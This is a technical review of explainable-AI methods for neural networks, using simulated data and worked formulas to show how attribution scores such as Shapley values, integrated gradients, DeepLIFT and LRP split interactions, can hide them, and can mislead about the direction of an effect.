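# Recovering interactions and effect direction from neural network explanations, tested on simulated data

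## True effects, trained networks and explanations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs are close to a set of recorded outcomes. A trained network can predict well, but it doesn't produce a table of coefficients as a linear regression does. Researchers need a separate method to find out which inputs matter, whether raising an input raises or lowers the output, and whether that effect depends on another input. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops these methods.

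On real data, it is hard to tell whether an explanation is right because nobody knows the true effects. Simulated data avoid this problem. A researcher chooses a formula that includes noise (the data-generating process), draws random inputs, computes the outcomes and trains a network on these data. The explanation should then recover the effects in the formula. Intrator and Intrator (2001), in *Interpreting neural-network results*, ran an early study of this kind. They objected that networks looked promising for medical and social research but gave only predictions, without showing how the inputs relate to the outcome.

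### What a network computes

The simplest useful network has one layer of hidden nodes between the inputs and the output. McInerney and Burke (2023), in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, give its formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

hₖ = s(w₀ₖ + Σⱼ wⱼₖxⱼ)

NN(x) = o(c₀ + Σₖ cₖhₖ)

Here the xⱼ are the input variables, which statisticians call covariates and machine-learning researchers call features. Each hidden node hₖ takes a weighted sum of them and passes it through a curved function s. The output node takes a weighted sum of the hidden nodes and passes it through o. For a continuous outcome, o leaves the sum as it is. For a yes-or-no outcome, o is usually the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns the sum z, called the logit or log odds, into a probability. Training searches for weights w and c that make the prediction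 error small.

A covariate therefore acts through one weight per hidden node, and no single weight is its effect. McInerney and Burke trained a network with two hidden nodes on US medical insurance charges. The number of children on the plan had a weight of 0.12 into one node and −0.22 into the other, but these weights alone don't determine whether charges rise with the number of children. The direction also depends on the output weights and on how steep s is at the point in question. Because s is curved, its steepness at each node depends on the other covariates, so the effect of one covariate can vary with the others even if no interaction was specified. This flexibility improved prediction, with a typical error of about $4,600 compared with $6,100 for a linear regression.

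### One prediction or a whole dataset

A feature attribution explains a single prediction. It gives every feature one signed score, and ideally, as Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, put it, the scores and a constant add up to the prediction. For a linear model there is a standard rule, which Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, write as

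aᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and x̃ is the baseline, a reference input against which the method measures the prediction. With a coefficient of 2, a value of 3 and a baseline value of 1, the score is 4. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x̃). For curved functions there are several ways to extend the rule, among them Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders in which features can be added.

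A feature's average attribution can depend on the baseline. Koenen and Wright simulated outcomes from Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, where X₂ has a mean of 2. If the network fits perfectly, the average attribution of X₂ is 2 against a baseline of zero and 0 against a baseline of the feature means, although the slope of X₂ in the formula is 1. So averaging attributions over many people does not, in general, give the feature's effect.

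A description of a covariate's effect across a dataset starts from a different calculation. The most common one is partial dependence. To get the partial dependence of the output on age at 40, the analyst sets age to 40 in every row of the data, leaves all other columns alone, runs the network on each row and averages the predictions:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f̂(v, zᵢ)

where f̂ is the fitted network, v the chosen value and zᵢ the other covariates in row i. Repeating this for many values gives a curve. McInerney and Burke subtract two points on it, PD(v + d) − PD(v), to obtain something that reads like a regression coefficient but may change along the range of the covariate. In the insurance data the effect of age was positive, grew until about 45 and then shrank.

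### Direction, main effects and interactions

Write f(x, z) for a function of the covariate of interest x and the remaining inputs z. The effect direction of x is the sign of f(x + d, z) − f(x, z) for a positive step d, with z held fixed. If the function splits into two parts, f(x, z) = a(x) + b(z), that difference is a(x + d) − a(x) whatever z may be. In that case x has a main effect and nothing else. An interaction is any departure from this additive form, and the second difference detects it from four outputs:

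[f(x + d, z′) − f(x, z′)] − [f(x + d, z) − f(x, z)]

The first bracket is the effect of x when the other inputs equal z′, and the second is its effect when they equal z. The result is always zero for an additive function, and it is 3 for f = 3x₁x₂ with steps of one unit. When a function is not additive, the main effect of x is usually defined as its partial dependence minus the overall mean, and interactions are whatever the main effects cannot account for. Butler and colleagues stress that interaction in this sense is unrelated to correlation between the inputs, so two covariates can be independent in the data and interact strongly in the model.

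Asking whether an effect "depends on the category" can mean two things. If the category is an input, such as sex or treatment group, the question is whether the slope of x differs between groups. The category can also be an output class. A network that sorts patients into three diagnoses has one output for each, and a higher age may raise the first output and lower the second without any interaction between inputs.

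A small example with a categorical input shows how an average can hide an effect:

f(x, g) = x − 2xg

The covariate x has mean 0. The group g is 0 for half the rows and 1 for the other half, independently of x. The function is x in group 0 (slope +1) and −x in group 1 (slope −1), so the second difference for a one-unit step in x is −1 − (+1) = −2. But the partial dependence on x is flat, because at any value v it is ½v + ½(−v) = 0. The partial dependence on g is also flat, because x averages to zero in both groups. The correlation between x and the output is zero too. Yet x and g together determine the output completely, and a one-unit change in x moves the output by one unit in every row.

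*XAI-Units* (2025), a set of small test models with known behaviour, includes the same construction, with a 0/1 category that switches the weight on a continuous feature between two values. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which the slope of one covariate was −5 or +5 depending on the sign of another, and fitted boosted decision trees to them. The trees learned the interaction, but the partial dependence plot suggested no meaningful relationship because it averaged over the observations. When the team plotted a separate curve for each observation, some curves rose and others fell, at roughly constant slopes.

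### The scale of the output

For a yes-or-no outcome, whether an interaction exists at all can depend on whether one looks at probabilities or at logits. Grossmann (2025), in *The Problem with Interactions*, works through a case with two binary treatments, here A and B. Three of the success rates are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, and the fourth is open. Suppose it is 8/15, or about 0.533:

| | Without B | With B | Effect of B |
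|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, without A | 0.600 | 0.300 | −0.300 |
| Probability, with A | 0.800 | 0.533 | −0.267 |
| Logit, without A | 0.405 | −0.847 | −1.253 |
| Logit, with A | 1.386 | 0.134 | −1.253 |

Treatment B multiplies the odds of success by 2/7 in both rows, so on the logit scale its effect is the same with and without A, and there is no interaction. On the probability scale, the effects differ by 0.033. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat towards its ends, so how much a given shift in the logit changes the probability depends on the starting point. *Non-significant p-values?*, a guide to logistic regression, makes the general point that converting logits back to probabilities introduces an interaction whether or not the analyst specified one.

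An interaction can even have opposite signs on the logit and probability scales. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) simulated a company whose mentoring programme lowers the logit of quitting by 1.46 for remote staff and by only 0.59 for on-site staff. The probability of quitting falls from 4.5% to 1.1% for remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% for on-site staff. The programme's effect on on-site staff is therefore weaker in logits but much stronger in probabilities, and both descriptions are correct. Which scale is useful depends on the decision. A firm that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should look at the probabilities.

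Explanations also depend on the scale. For a model that is additive in the log odds, *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that a feature's Shapley value depends on the other features on the probability scale but not on the log-odds scale. A simulation that defines its effects on the log-odds scale but explains the probability can therefore count interactions as false when they are real on the probability scale. The interaction in x − 2xg is present on both scales. The slope of x is +1 in one group and −1 in the other, and the logistic function, like any increasing function, keeps those signs opposite.

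### Process, network and explanation

A simulation involves the true process f, the fitted network f̂, and the explanation computed from f̂. The explanation can be judged against either f or f̂, and one that is entirely faithful to f̂ may still be wrong about f. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the outcome in the process from those that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the correct relationship.

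In the x − 2xg example, if training on a small, noisy dataset produces a network with nearly constant output, a perfect explainer will show that x has no effect. This is true of the network but not of the process that generated the data. If the network has instead learned the formula exactly, a partial dependence plot for x will still be flat. More data would help in the first case but not in the second.

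Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, analyse the two steps for partial dependence. The gap between the true curve and the estimated one is the sum of two gaps:

(PD of f − PD of f̂) + (PD of f̂ − its estimate from n rows)

One part of the error comes from the model and the other from the explanation. Each can contain systematic and random error, and the random part of the explanation's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In one of their simulations, the true function was x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, with 10,000 rows. On held-out data, the mean squared error of the curve for x₁ was 0.002 for a well-tuned additive model with pairwise terms and 0.18 for well-tuned boosted trees. The explanation method was the same, and nearly all of the trees' error was systematic error in the model. The two covariates had a correlation of 0.9, so partial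 dependence also evaluated the trees at combinations that rarely occur in training, which probably increased the error. Neither model was a neural network, but the decomposition holds for any fitted model. It compares the estimated average with the true average, so it can't be used to detect effects that averaging hides. In the x − 2xg example, the true average is flat, so a flat estimate would count as perfect.

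With networks, the first step is unstable because the search for good weights can end at many different solutions, so two training runs on the same data may yield different functions. Intrator and Intrator focused their study on this problem. They used techniques to make the interpretation robust and compared several forms of regularization, meaning penalties or constraints that keep a network from fitting noise. They concluded that networks with sufficient regularization can be reliably interpreted. A forerunner of this study, *Robust Interpretation of Neural Network models* (1997), concluded more guardedly that the method works well but that networks may sometimes be misinterpreted, especially where their approximation to the true model is less robust. The two conclusions are compatible, but the later one depends heavily on what counts as sufficient regularization. Researchers can check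 an interpretation against the true formula only when the data are simulated.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) first tests the explainer on the true formula instead of a trained model, to find out how much of an error comes from the explainer. No training has taken place, so any mistake must come from the explainer. Oh then trains a network and two kinds of tree model on 3,000 noisy rows from the same formula and repeats the test.

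### Scoring the answers

Most simulation studies summarise the match between explanation and truth in a few numbers. The correlation between estimated and true effects is 1 when the two lie exactly on a rising line, and it doesn't change if every estimate is ten times too large. Sign agreement is the share of estimates with the correct sign. It ignores size, and guessing gets about half of the signs right. Both measures need a true value for the same quantity that the method estimates. Koenen and Wright object to the common practice of scoring attributions against the formula's gradients. For example, the term 2x has a slope of +2 at x = −1, but its contribution measured from zero is −2, so a correct attribution would fail the sign test.

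Other measures score how well a method identifies the pairs that truly interact. Precision@k is the share of true pairs among the k highest-scoring pairs, where k is the number of pairs that truly interact. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't interact, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is much more lenient. For example, Oh's formulas have eight inputs and therefore 28 possible pairs. If only one pair truly interacts and a method ranks it second, precision@k is 0, while AUROC is 26/27, or 0.96.

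Oh compared a method that averages second differences over background rows with k-SII, an interaction score from the Shapley family. Given the true formulas, they reached a precision@k of 0.998 and 1.000, respectively. On the trained networks, precision@k was 0.856 and 0.948, and AUROC was 0.955 and 0.988. The networks don't account for all of that drop. Oh attributes the gap between the two methods mainly to formulas with several interactions, where sampling noise in the second differences competes with weak true signals. Both methods recovered signs more reliably than rankings. On the networks, where the true local interaction was known, the second-difference method got the sign right every time and k-SII did so in 97.6% of cases.

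Precision@k has no meaning for a purely additive formula, because there are no true pairs to find. Oh instead reports the largest interaction score that a method gives to any pair, as a fraction of the output's standard deviation. Both methods gave exactly zero when applied directly to the additive formula. They gave 0.023 and 0.012 when applied to networks trained on data from the formula, because the networks had acquired small interactions in training that are not in the formula.

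## How single-feature scores divide an interaction

Most attribution methods give one score per feature and none for pairs. When two features interact, each feature's score has to include some share of the joint effect, and methods divide it differently. For example, the function f = x₁·x₂ outputs 6 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Changing either input alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0, so the whole 6 comes from the interaction.

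### Scores from the slope at one point

The gradient method scores each feature by the slope of the output at the input in question:

aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The slope of x₁·x₂ in x₁ is x₂, and its slope in x₂ is x₁, so the scores at (2, 3) are (3, 2). The method has no baseline, and the sum of the scores has no particular meaning. A gradient is a rate of change and can rank features differently from their contributions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar adds $1.05 to the forecast if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000.

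Gradient times input turns the rate into a contribution by multiplying it by the feature's value:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The scores are meant to sum to the output. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, derive the method from a straight-line approximation of the function at x, which they extend back to an input of zero. The method ignores the output at zero and the error of the approximation. For a linear function without a constant, both are zero, so the scores sum to the output exactly. For x₁·x₂, the scores are 2 · 3 = 6 and 3 · 2 = 6, which add up to 12, twice the output. Each feature receives the entire product, so the scores for a product of three features would sum to three times the output.

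Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works on the network's nodes instead of the formula. It starts with the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Node j has a relevance Rⱼ, and the nodes below it receive shares in proportion to what they fed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of the lower node, wᵢⱼ is the weight between the two nodes, and zⱼ is the total input to node j, including its constant term (the bias). The bias also receives a share, so the input scores sum to the output minus the biases' shares.

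Many networks use ReLU, max(0, z), as their activation function. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP is equivalent to gradient times input when a network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs. Such a network is piecewise linear, so it can only approximate x₁·x₂. If it has the right output and slopes at (2, 3), it computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6 near that point. LRP then gives each feature a score of 6, and the biases absorb the remaining −6.

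A different network for the same product gives different scores. Take two hidden nodes that square their inputs:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

At (2, 3), the first node contributes 6.25 and the second −0.25. LRP splits the 6.25 into 2.5 for x₁ and 3.75 for x₂, and the −0.25 into 0.5 for x₁ and −0.75 for x₂. Each feature's total is 3. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object to LRP because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. In a simulation study, LRP scores can therefore vary between training runs even if every trained network computes the same function.

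### Scores measured from a baseline

DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it compares two runs of the network, one on the input x and one on a baseline x̃ that the analyst chooses. At each curved function s, the standard "Rescale" rule replaces the slope with the average slope between the two runs:

m = (s(z) − s(z̃)) / (z − z̃)

The method multiplies together these values and the weights along each path from a feature to the output. It then adds the products for all the paths and multiplies the sum by xᵢ − x̃ᵢ. The biases cancel in the comparison, so the scores sum to f(x) − f(x̃). In the network with two squaring nodes, DeepLIFT gives scores of (3, 3) for a baseline of zero.

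*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT to handle outputs that level off. Its example is a small network whose output rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At (1, 1) both gradients are zero, and setting either input to zero doesn't change the output. Gradient, gradient times input and removing one feature at a time therefore all give (0, 0). DeepLIFT gives (½, ½) because it measures the whole rise from the baseline. The levelling-off is an interaction, since either input alone raises the output by 1 and both together also raise it by only 1.

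The sum property can fail in networks that multiply internal signals, such as LSTMs, which were once common for text. Ancona and colleagues give the counterexample ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At (2, 3), if DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient for the multiplication, it gives each feature a score of 3, so the scores sum to 6 although the output is 3.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, needs only the function. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

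aᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̃ + α(x − x̃))/∂xᵢ dα

For x₁·x₂, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3) passes through (2α, 3α). The slope in x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, so the score for x₁ is 2 · 1.5 = 3. The slope in x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so the score for x₂ is 3 · 1 = 3. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x̃) for any network with the usual nonlinear activation functions. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. DeepLIFT is a faster approximation of the same average. With one hidden layer and a linear output, DeepLIFT matches the exact integral, because the input to each hidden node changes at a constant rate along the line.

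Shapley values replace the straight line with steps. Starting from the baseline, the method switches one feature at a time to its actual value and records how much the output changes. It then averages over all orders:

aᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here p is the number of features, S is a set of features that come before i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, x₁ and x₂, there are two orders. In each order, the first feature leaves the output at 0 and the second adds 6, so each feature's average contribution is 3.

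*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several ways to compute v(S). The simplest sets absent features to one baseline. Another averages over many baselines from the data, so the scores sum to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. A third averages only over rows that match the input on the present features, and it can give a non-zero score to a feature the model doesn't use. In the paper's linear model of diabetes progression, which used three of ten features, it gave non-zero scores to the other seven. SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, includes versions of more than one kind.

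| Method | Baseline | Scores sum to | x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) | 1.5x₁ + x₂ at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | Nothing in particular | (3, 2) | (1.5, 1) |
| Gradient times input | Zero, implicitly | The output, if the function is linear without a constant | (6, 6) | (3, 3) |
| LRP | Zero, implicitly | The output minus what biases absorb | (6, 6) or (3, 3), depending on the network | (3, 3) in a linear network |
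| DeepLIFT | Chosen | f(x) − f(x̃), unless the network multiplies signals | (3, 3) with one hidden layer | (3, 3) |
| Integrated gradients | Chosen | f(x) − f(x̃) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Shapley values | Chosen input or dataset | f(x) minus the output or average output at the baseline | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

The even split of x₁·x₂ does not hold for every interaction. For x₁²·x₂ at (2, 3), where the output is 12, integrated gradients gives (8, 4) and Shapley values give (6, 6). Sundararajan and colleagues show a sharper disagreement for the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the full output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole line. Shapley values give ½ to each, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have been switched. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. DeepLIFT's Rescale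 rule also gives everything to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues considered this misleading and added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions to a node separately and gives the even split.

### Why one set of scores cannot reveal an interaction

The last column of the table shows 1.5x₁ + x₂, a function with no interaction. At the point (2, 3), each feature contributes 3 regardless of the other's value. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores, (3, 3), for this function as for the product, where neither feature contributes anything alone. Someone who sees only the scores and the output of 6 cannot tell the two functions apart.

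The same holds for any scores that sum to f(x) − f(x̃). Dividing each feature's score by the feature's difference from its baseline value gives the coefficients of a linear function with the same scores and the same change in output as the original. A feature that equals its baseline value has a score of zero under these methods and can be left out. The gradient doesn't help either, since 3x₁ + 2x₂ has the gradient (3, 2) everywhere. Butler and colleagues state that the attributions alone are not enough to detect an interaction.

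Ancona and colleagues trace the problem to the number of scores available. They require that, for any set of features, the scores add up to the drop in output when those features are set to zero. For the product at (2, 3), removing x₁, x₂ or both lowers the output by 6, so the two scores would each have to be 6 and also sum to 6, which is impossible. Removing features one at a time gives (6, 6), which matches only the single removals, while integrated gradients gives (3, 3), which matches only the joint removal. They prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and one-at-a-time removal meet the requirement for sets of every size only if the model behaves linearly. In that case, all five methods give the same scores.

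An interaction can cancel a feature's score entirely. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) uses a network for "exclusive or", whose output is high when exactly one of two binary inputs is on. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of zero at (1, 1), because the scores must add up to the change in output, which is zero, and the function treats the two inputs alike. These are the same scores it gives at (0, 0), where neither input has changed, even though at (1, 1) either input alone would have raised the output.

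### What many predictions show together

A whole dataset of scores contains more information than the scores for one row. In an additive function, the score of x₁ from integrated gradients or from Shapley values with a fixed baseline depends on x₁ alone. For 1.5x₁ + x₂ it is always 1.5x₁, so a plot of the score against x₁ is a line. For x₁·x₂ the score is x₁x₂/2, so among rows with x₁ = 2 it ranges from −3 to 3 as x₂ does. Two rows with the same x₁ and different scores therefore rule out an additive function, provided the calculation is exact and the baseline is the same. The same test works for the exclusive-or network, where x₁ = 1 scores 1 when x₂ is off and 0 when x₂ is on.

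*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual display, the SHAP dependence plot. Each point is one observation, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Interactions spread the points vertically.

This spread does not show which other feature is involved in the interaction. If x₂ and x₃ have the same distribution and are independent of x₁, the plot of x₁'s scores looks much the same whether the model computes x₁·x₂ or x₁·x₃. Analysts usually colour the points by a second feature and look for a pattern. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) does this for a model of mortality, in which the scores for systolic blood pressure vary widely and the colouring suggests an interaction with age. The paper treats the colouring only as a suggestion and confirms the interaction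 with SHAP interaction values, which give the pair its own score. Herbinger and colleagues note that patterns become hard to see when the interactions are complex, for example when several features modify the same effect.

The form of the interaction is also hard to read from the plot. In the product example, the true slope of x₁ among rows with x₂ = 3 is 3, but the scores rise by only 1.5 per unit because the other half of the interaction is in the scores of x₂. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) reports a similar problem with the Friedman function, a standard test formula in which two inputs enter through sin(πx₁x₂). The SHAP plot for x₁ showed the interaction with x₂ but did not make clear that both effects are nearly flat when both inputs are small. Curves of the model's output for individual observations showed the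 interaction more directly.

Scatter can have other causes. Shapley programs often sample only some of the orders, which adds noise. Scoring a probability instead of an additive logit also produces scatter. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, the logit is x₁ + x₂ and the baseline is zero. The probability score for x₁ = 100 is 0.5 when x₂ is 0 but 0.25 when x₂ is 100.

*Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of background light in a Hubble Space Telescope camera, instead takes conspicuous scatter as a sign that the data do not tightly constrain how a parameter affects the model's prediction. It draws a band around the points and treats any curve that fits inside the band as compatible with the result. The two readings need not conflict, because the scatter may come from small, erratic interactions that the model learned in training.

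Shrikumar and colleagues tested such plots on a known interaction. They generated 200-letter DNA sequences and inserted short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 recognise. Equal numbers of sequences contained both patterns, only the GATA1 pattern, only the TAL1 pattern, or neither. One of the network's three tasks was to recognise sequences with both, which is an interaction by construction. The team plotted the score of each TAL1 match against the strength of the match and coloured each point by the patterns in its sequence. If a method reveals the cooperation, matches in sequences with both patterns should score higher than equally strong matches in sequences with only one.

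With guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals, the two groups of points overlapped, which hid the cooperation. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less even when both patterns were present. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this. The failure resembles the min(x₁, x₂) example, where some methods give one of two necessary inputs no credit. The team already knew which partner to colour by, which gave the plots an advantage in this test.

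### Four methods on one network

Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2024), in *nn2poly*, compared four methods on a single network trained on data from

Y = 2 − 2X₁ + 5X₂X₃ + 3X₄

plus a little noise. They drew 500 rows of five independent standard normal inputs, of which X₅ has no effect, and rescaled all variables to run from −1 to 1. The network had three hidden layers with 50, 100 and 50 nodes. Its weights were subject to limits that the paper's own method, which rewrites a network as a polynomial, requires. The team applied LRP, gradient times input, SHAP and LIME to the 125 held-out rows. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around one prediction and uses its coefficients as the explanation. For each method, the paper shows box plots of the absolute scores of the five inputs.

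The four pictures differed so much that the paper calls the results radically different:

- LIME gave X₂ and X₃ very small scores, and X₁ and X₄ large and variable ones.
- Gradient times input gave X₂ and X₃ more variable scores than the other inputs, which the paper considers a possible sign of interaction.
- SHAP showed no clear sign of the interaction, apart from some extreme outliers for X₂ and X₃.
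- LRP showed similar outliers and gave X₄ more relevance than the other inputs.

All four correctly showed that X₅ has no effect, but none showed the direction of the other effects, because the plots use absolute values. Koenen and Wright, whose innsight package produced the plots, made absolute values the default because global summaries usually focus on the strength of effects.

Much of the disagreement follows from how the methods work. Suppose the network had learned the formula exactly. With a baseline of zero for every input, the scores in the original units would be:

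| Input | Shapley score | Median size | Gradient times input | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | −2X₁ | 1.35 | −2X₁ | 1.35 |
| X₄ | 3X₄ | 2.02 | 3X₄ | 2.02 |
| X₂ and X₃, each | 2.5X₂X₃ | 0.91 | 5X₂X₃ | 1.83 |

The interaction has the largest coefficient in the formula, but a typical Shapley score for X₂ is smaller than one for X₁. A product of two normal variables is usually close to zero and occasionally very large, which matches the low boxes and extreme outliers in the SHAP plot. The scores for X₁ and X₂ have average sizes of about 1.60 and 1.59, so a ranking by average SHAP value would place them almost level. Gradient times input counts the product twice, which doubles the spread for X₂ and X₃ and makes them stand out.

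LIME's scores are probably small for a different reason. If LIME fits its linear model over a wide region around zero, the positive and negative slopes of X₂ cancel, as the slopes of x did in x − 2xg.

These calculations assume a perfect network, and rescaling shifts the zero point slightly, so they explain the general pattern but not every box. The comparison covers only one formula and one trained network, relies on judging the plots by eye, and reduces each input's scores to a box. Plotting X₂'s SHAP values against X₂, with points coloured by X₃, would probably have shown the interaction clearly, since X₂ has no other effect in the formula.

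### An interaction hidden by a reference value of zero

The display can hide an interaction even when the network is built to be readable. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, designed a network (xNN) that consists of separate subnetworks. Each subnetwork takes one weighted sum of the inputs and learns one curve, and the output is a weighted sum of the curves. The team simulated six independent inputs, uniform between −1 and 1, and the outcome

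y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂² + 0.5x₃x₄ + 0.3x₅² + noise

The sixth input has no effect. An xNN with 20 subnetworks reached a mean squared error of 0.0028 on held-out data, close to the minimum of 0.0025 that the noise allows. Two of its subnetworks captured the interaction between x₃ and x₄ by learning quadratic curves, one of a weighted sum in which the two inputs had equal weights and the other of a weighted sum in which their weights had opposite signs. Subtracting one quadratic from the other gives a product of x₃ and x₄, by the same identity as in the network with two squaring nodes.

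The paper also plots a "conditional effect" for each input, which is the network's output as that input varies while all others stay at zero. The plots correctly showed a line for x₁ and parabolas for x₂ and x₅. They were flat for x₃ and x₄, because the term 0.5x₃x₄ is zero whenever either input is zero. Vaughan and colleagues note that this is expected for such an interaction. The true conditional effects, drawn on the same plots, are also flat, so the estimates were accurate but did not show that x₃ and x₄ matter. With x₄ held at 1, the plot for x₃ would rise with a slope of 0.5, and with x₄ held at −1 it would fall with a slope of −0.5.

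A conditional effect is the first step of a Shapley calculation, when one feature changes and all others stay at the baseline. Shapley values also include the orders in which x₄ changes before x₃, so x₃ receives a score of 0.25x₃x₄, which is zero only when x₃ or x₄ is zero.

The paper's other simulation uses the outcome exp(x₁) · sin(x₂) plus noise. Setting the reference value to zero hides the effect of x₁ but not that of x₂. The formula reduces to sin(x₂) when x₁ is zero, but it gives zero for every x₁ when x₂ is zero. The true conditional effect of x₁ is therefore flat, even though at x₂ = 1, moving x₁ from −1 to 1 raises the outcome from about 0.31 to 2.29.

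## Reading the direction of a covariate's effect

People often take the sign of a feature's attribution for the direction of the feature's effect. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), a study of why SHAP can give different explanations of the same prediction, says that the sign of a Shapley value "indicates the direction of that influence". This is true if influence means whether the feature's value moved the prediction above or below the baseline. The effect direction doesn't depend on the baseline, because it compares the current input with one in which the covariate is higher.

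### Why a positive effect can get a negative score

As Koenen and Wright note, a feature's Shapley value in a linear model is β(x − x̄), where x̄ is the feature's mean. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to a risk score for every year of age, and the mean age in the data is 50. The table gives the score for age under three baselines:

| Age | Score, baseline 50 (the mean) | Score, baseline 30 | Score, baseline 70 | Effect of one more year |
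|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −5 | +5 | −15 | +0.5 |
| 60 | +5 | +15 | −5 | +0.5 |

Each additional year of age raises the output by 0.5 for everyone. But the 40-year-old gets a score of −5 against the mean, because being younger than average lowers that person's predicted risk. Against a baseline of 30, the same person gets +5, and against a baseline of 70, even the 60-year-old gets a negative score. The sign of the score depends on the sign of β and on whether the person is older or younger than the baseline.

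If the ages lie symmetrically around the mean, half of the scores are negative. In a simulation study, the signs of the scores would then agree with the sign of β 50% of the time, even though every score is correct.

In a linear model, dividing the score by x − x̃, the difference between the input and the baseline, gives β. In a curved function, the same division gives the average slope between the baseline and the input, which can have the opposite sign to the slope at the input. For example, if f(x) = x² and the baseline is 3, the score at x = −1 is 1 − 9 = −8, and dividing by the difference of −4 gives +2. But the slope at −1 is −2, so a small increase in x lowers the output.

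### The slope of the scores

The usual fix is to read the direction from the slope of the points in a SHAP dependence plot. This works exactly in an additive model. If a(x) is the feature's part of the function, its score is a(x) minus a constant that depends on the baseline, and the constant cancels when we subtract one score from another. In the age example, the score rises by 10 between ages 40 and 60 under all three baselines, or 0.5 per year.

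*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) simulates data with four covariates. For 200 test observations, such plots reproduced the regression relationships when they used marginal Shapley values, which fill in absent features without regard to their correlation with the present ones. Conditional Shapley values, which account for this correlation, attributed 25% of the outcome's variation to one covariate instead of 11%, mostly by reducing the share of a correlated covariate. The slope in a plot of conditional values can therefore mix a covariate's own effect with the effects of covariates correlated with it.

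A single slope also misrepresents U-shaped effects. Koenen and Wright's example formula contains the term X₃², with X₃ uniform between −1 and 2. The mean of X₃² is 1, so with a perfect network the Shapley value of X₃ is X₃² − 1. A straight line fitted to these values against X₃ has a slope of +1, but for the third of observations with X₃ below zero, a small increase in X₃ lowers the outcome. If X₃ ran from −1 to 1, the fitted slope would be zero. A plot of the Shapley values against X₃ shows the U, but a single slope or correlation hides it.

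Effects that reverse between groups are harder, because here the plot can mislead too. For a linear model with pairwise interactions there is an exact formula, which *B-SLIM* (2026) uses to explain how the effect of a treatment varies between people:

φⱼ = βⱼxⱼ* + ½ Σₖ βⱼₖ(xⱼ*xₖ* − E[xⱼ*xₖ*])

The stars mark covariates measured from their means, and E is the average over the data. Each feature's score is its main effect plus half of every interaction that includes it. In the earlier example x − 2xg, with two equal groups, the main effect of x is zero and the interaction coefficient is −2, so the score of x is x/2 in group 0 and −x/2 in group 1. A single line fitted to all the points is flat, while separate lines for the two groups have slopes with the right signs but half the right size.

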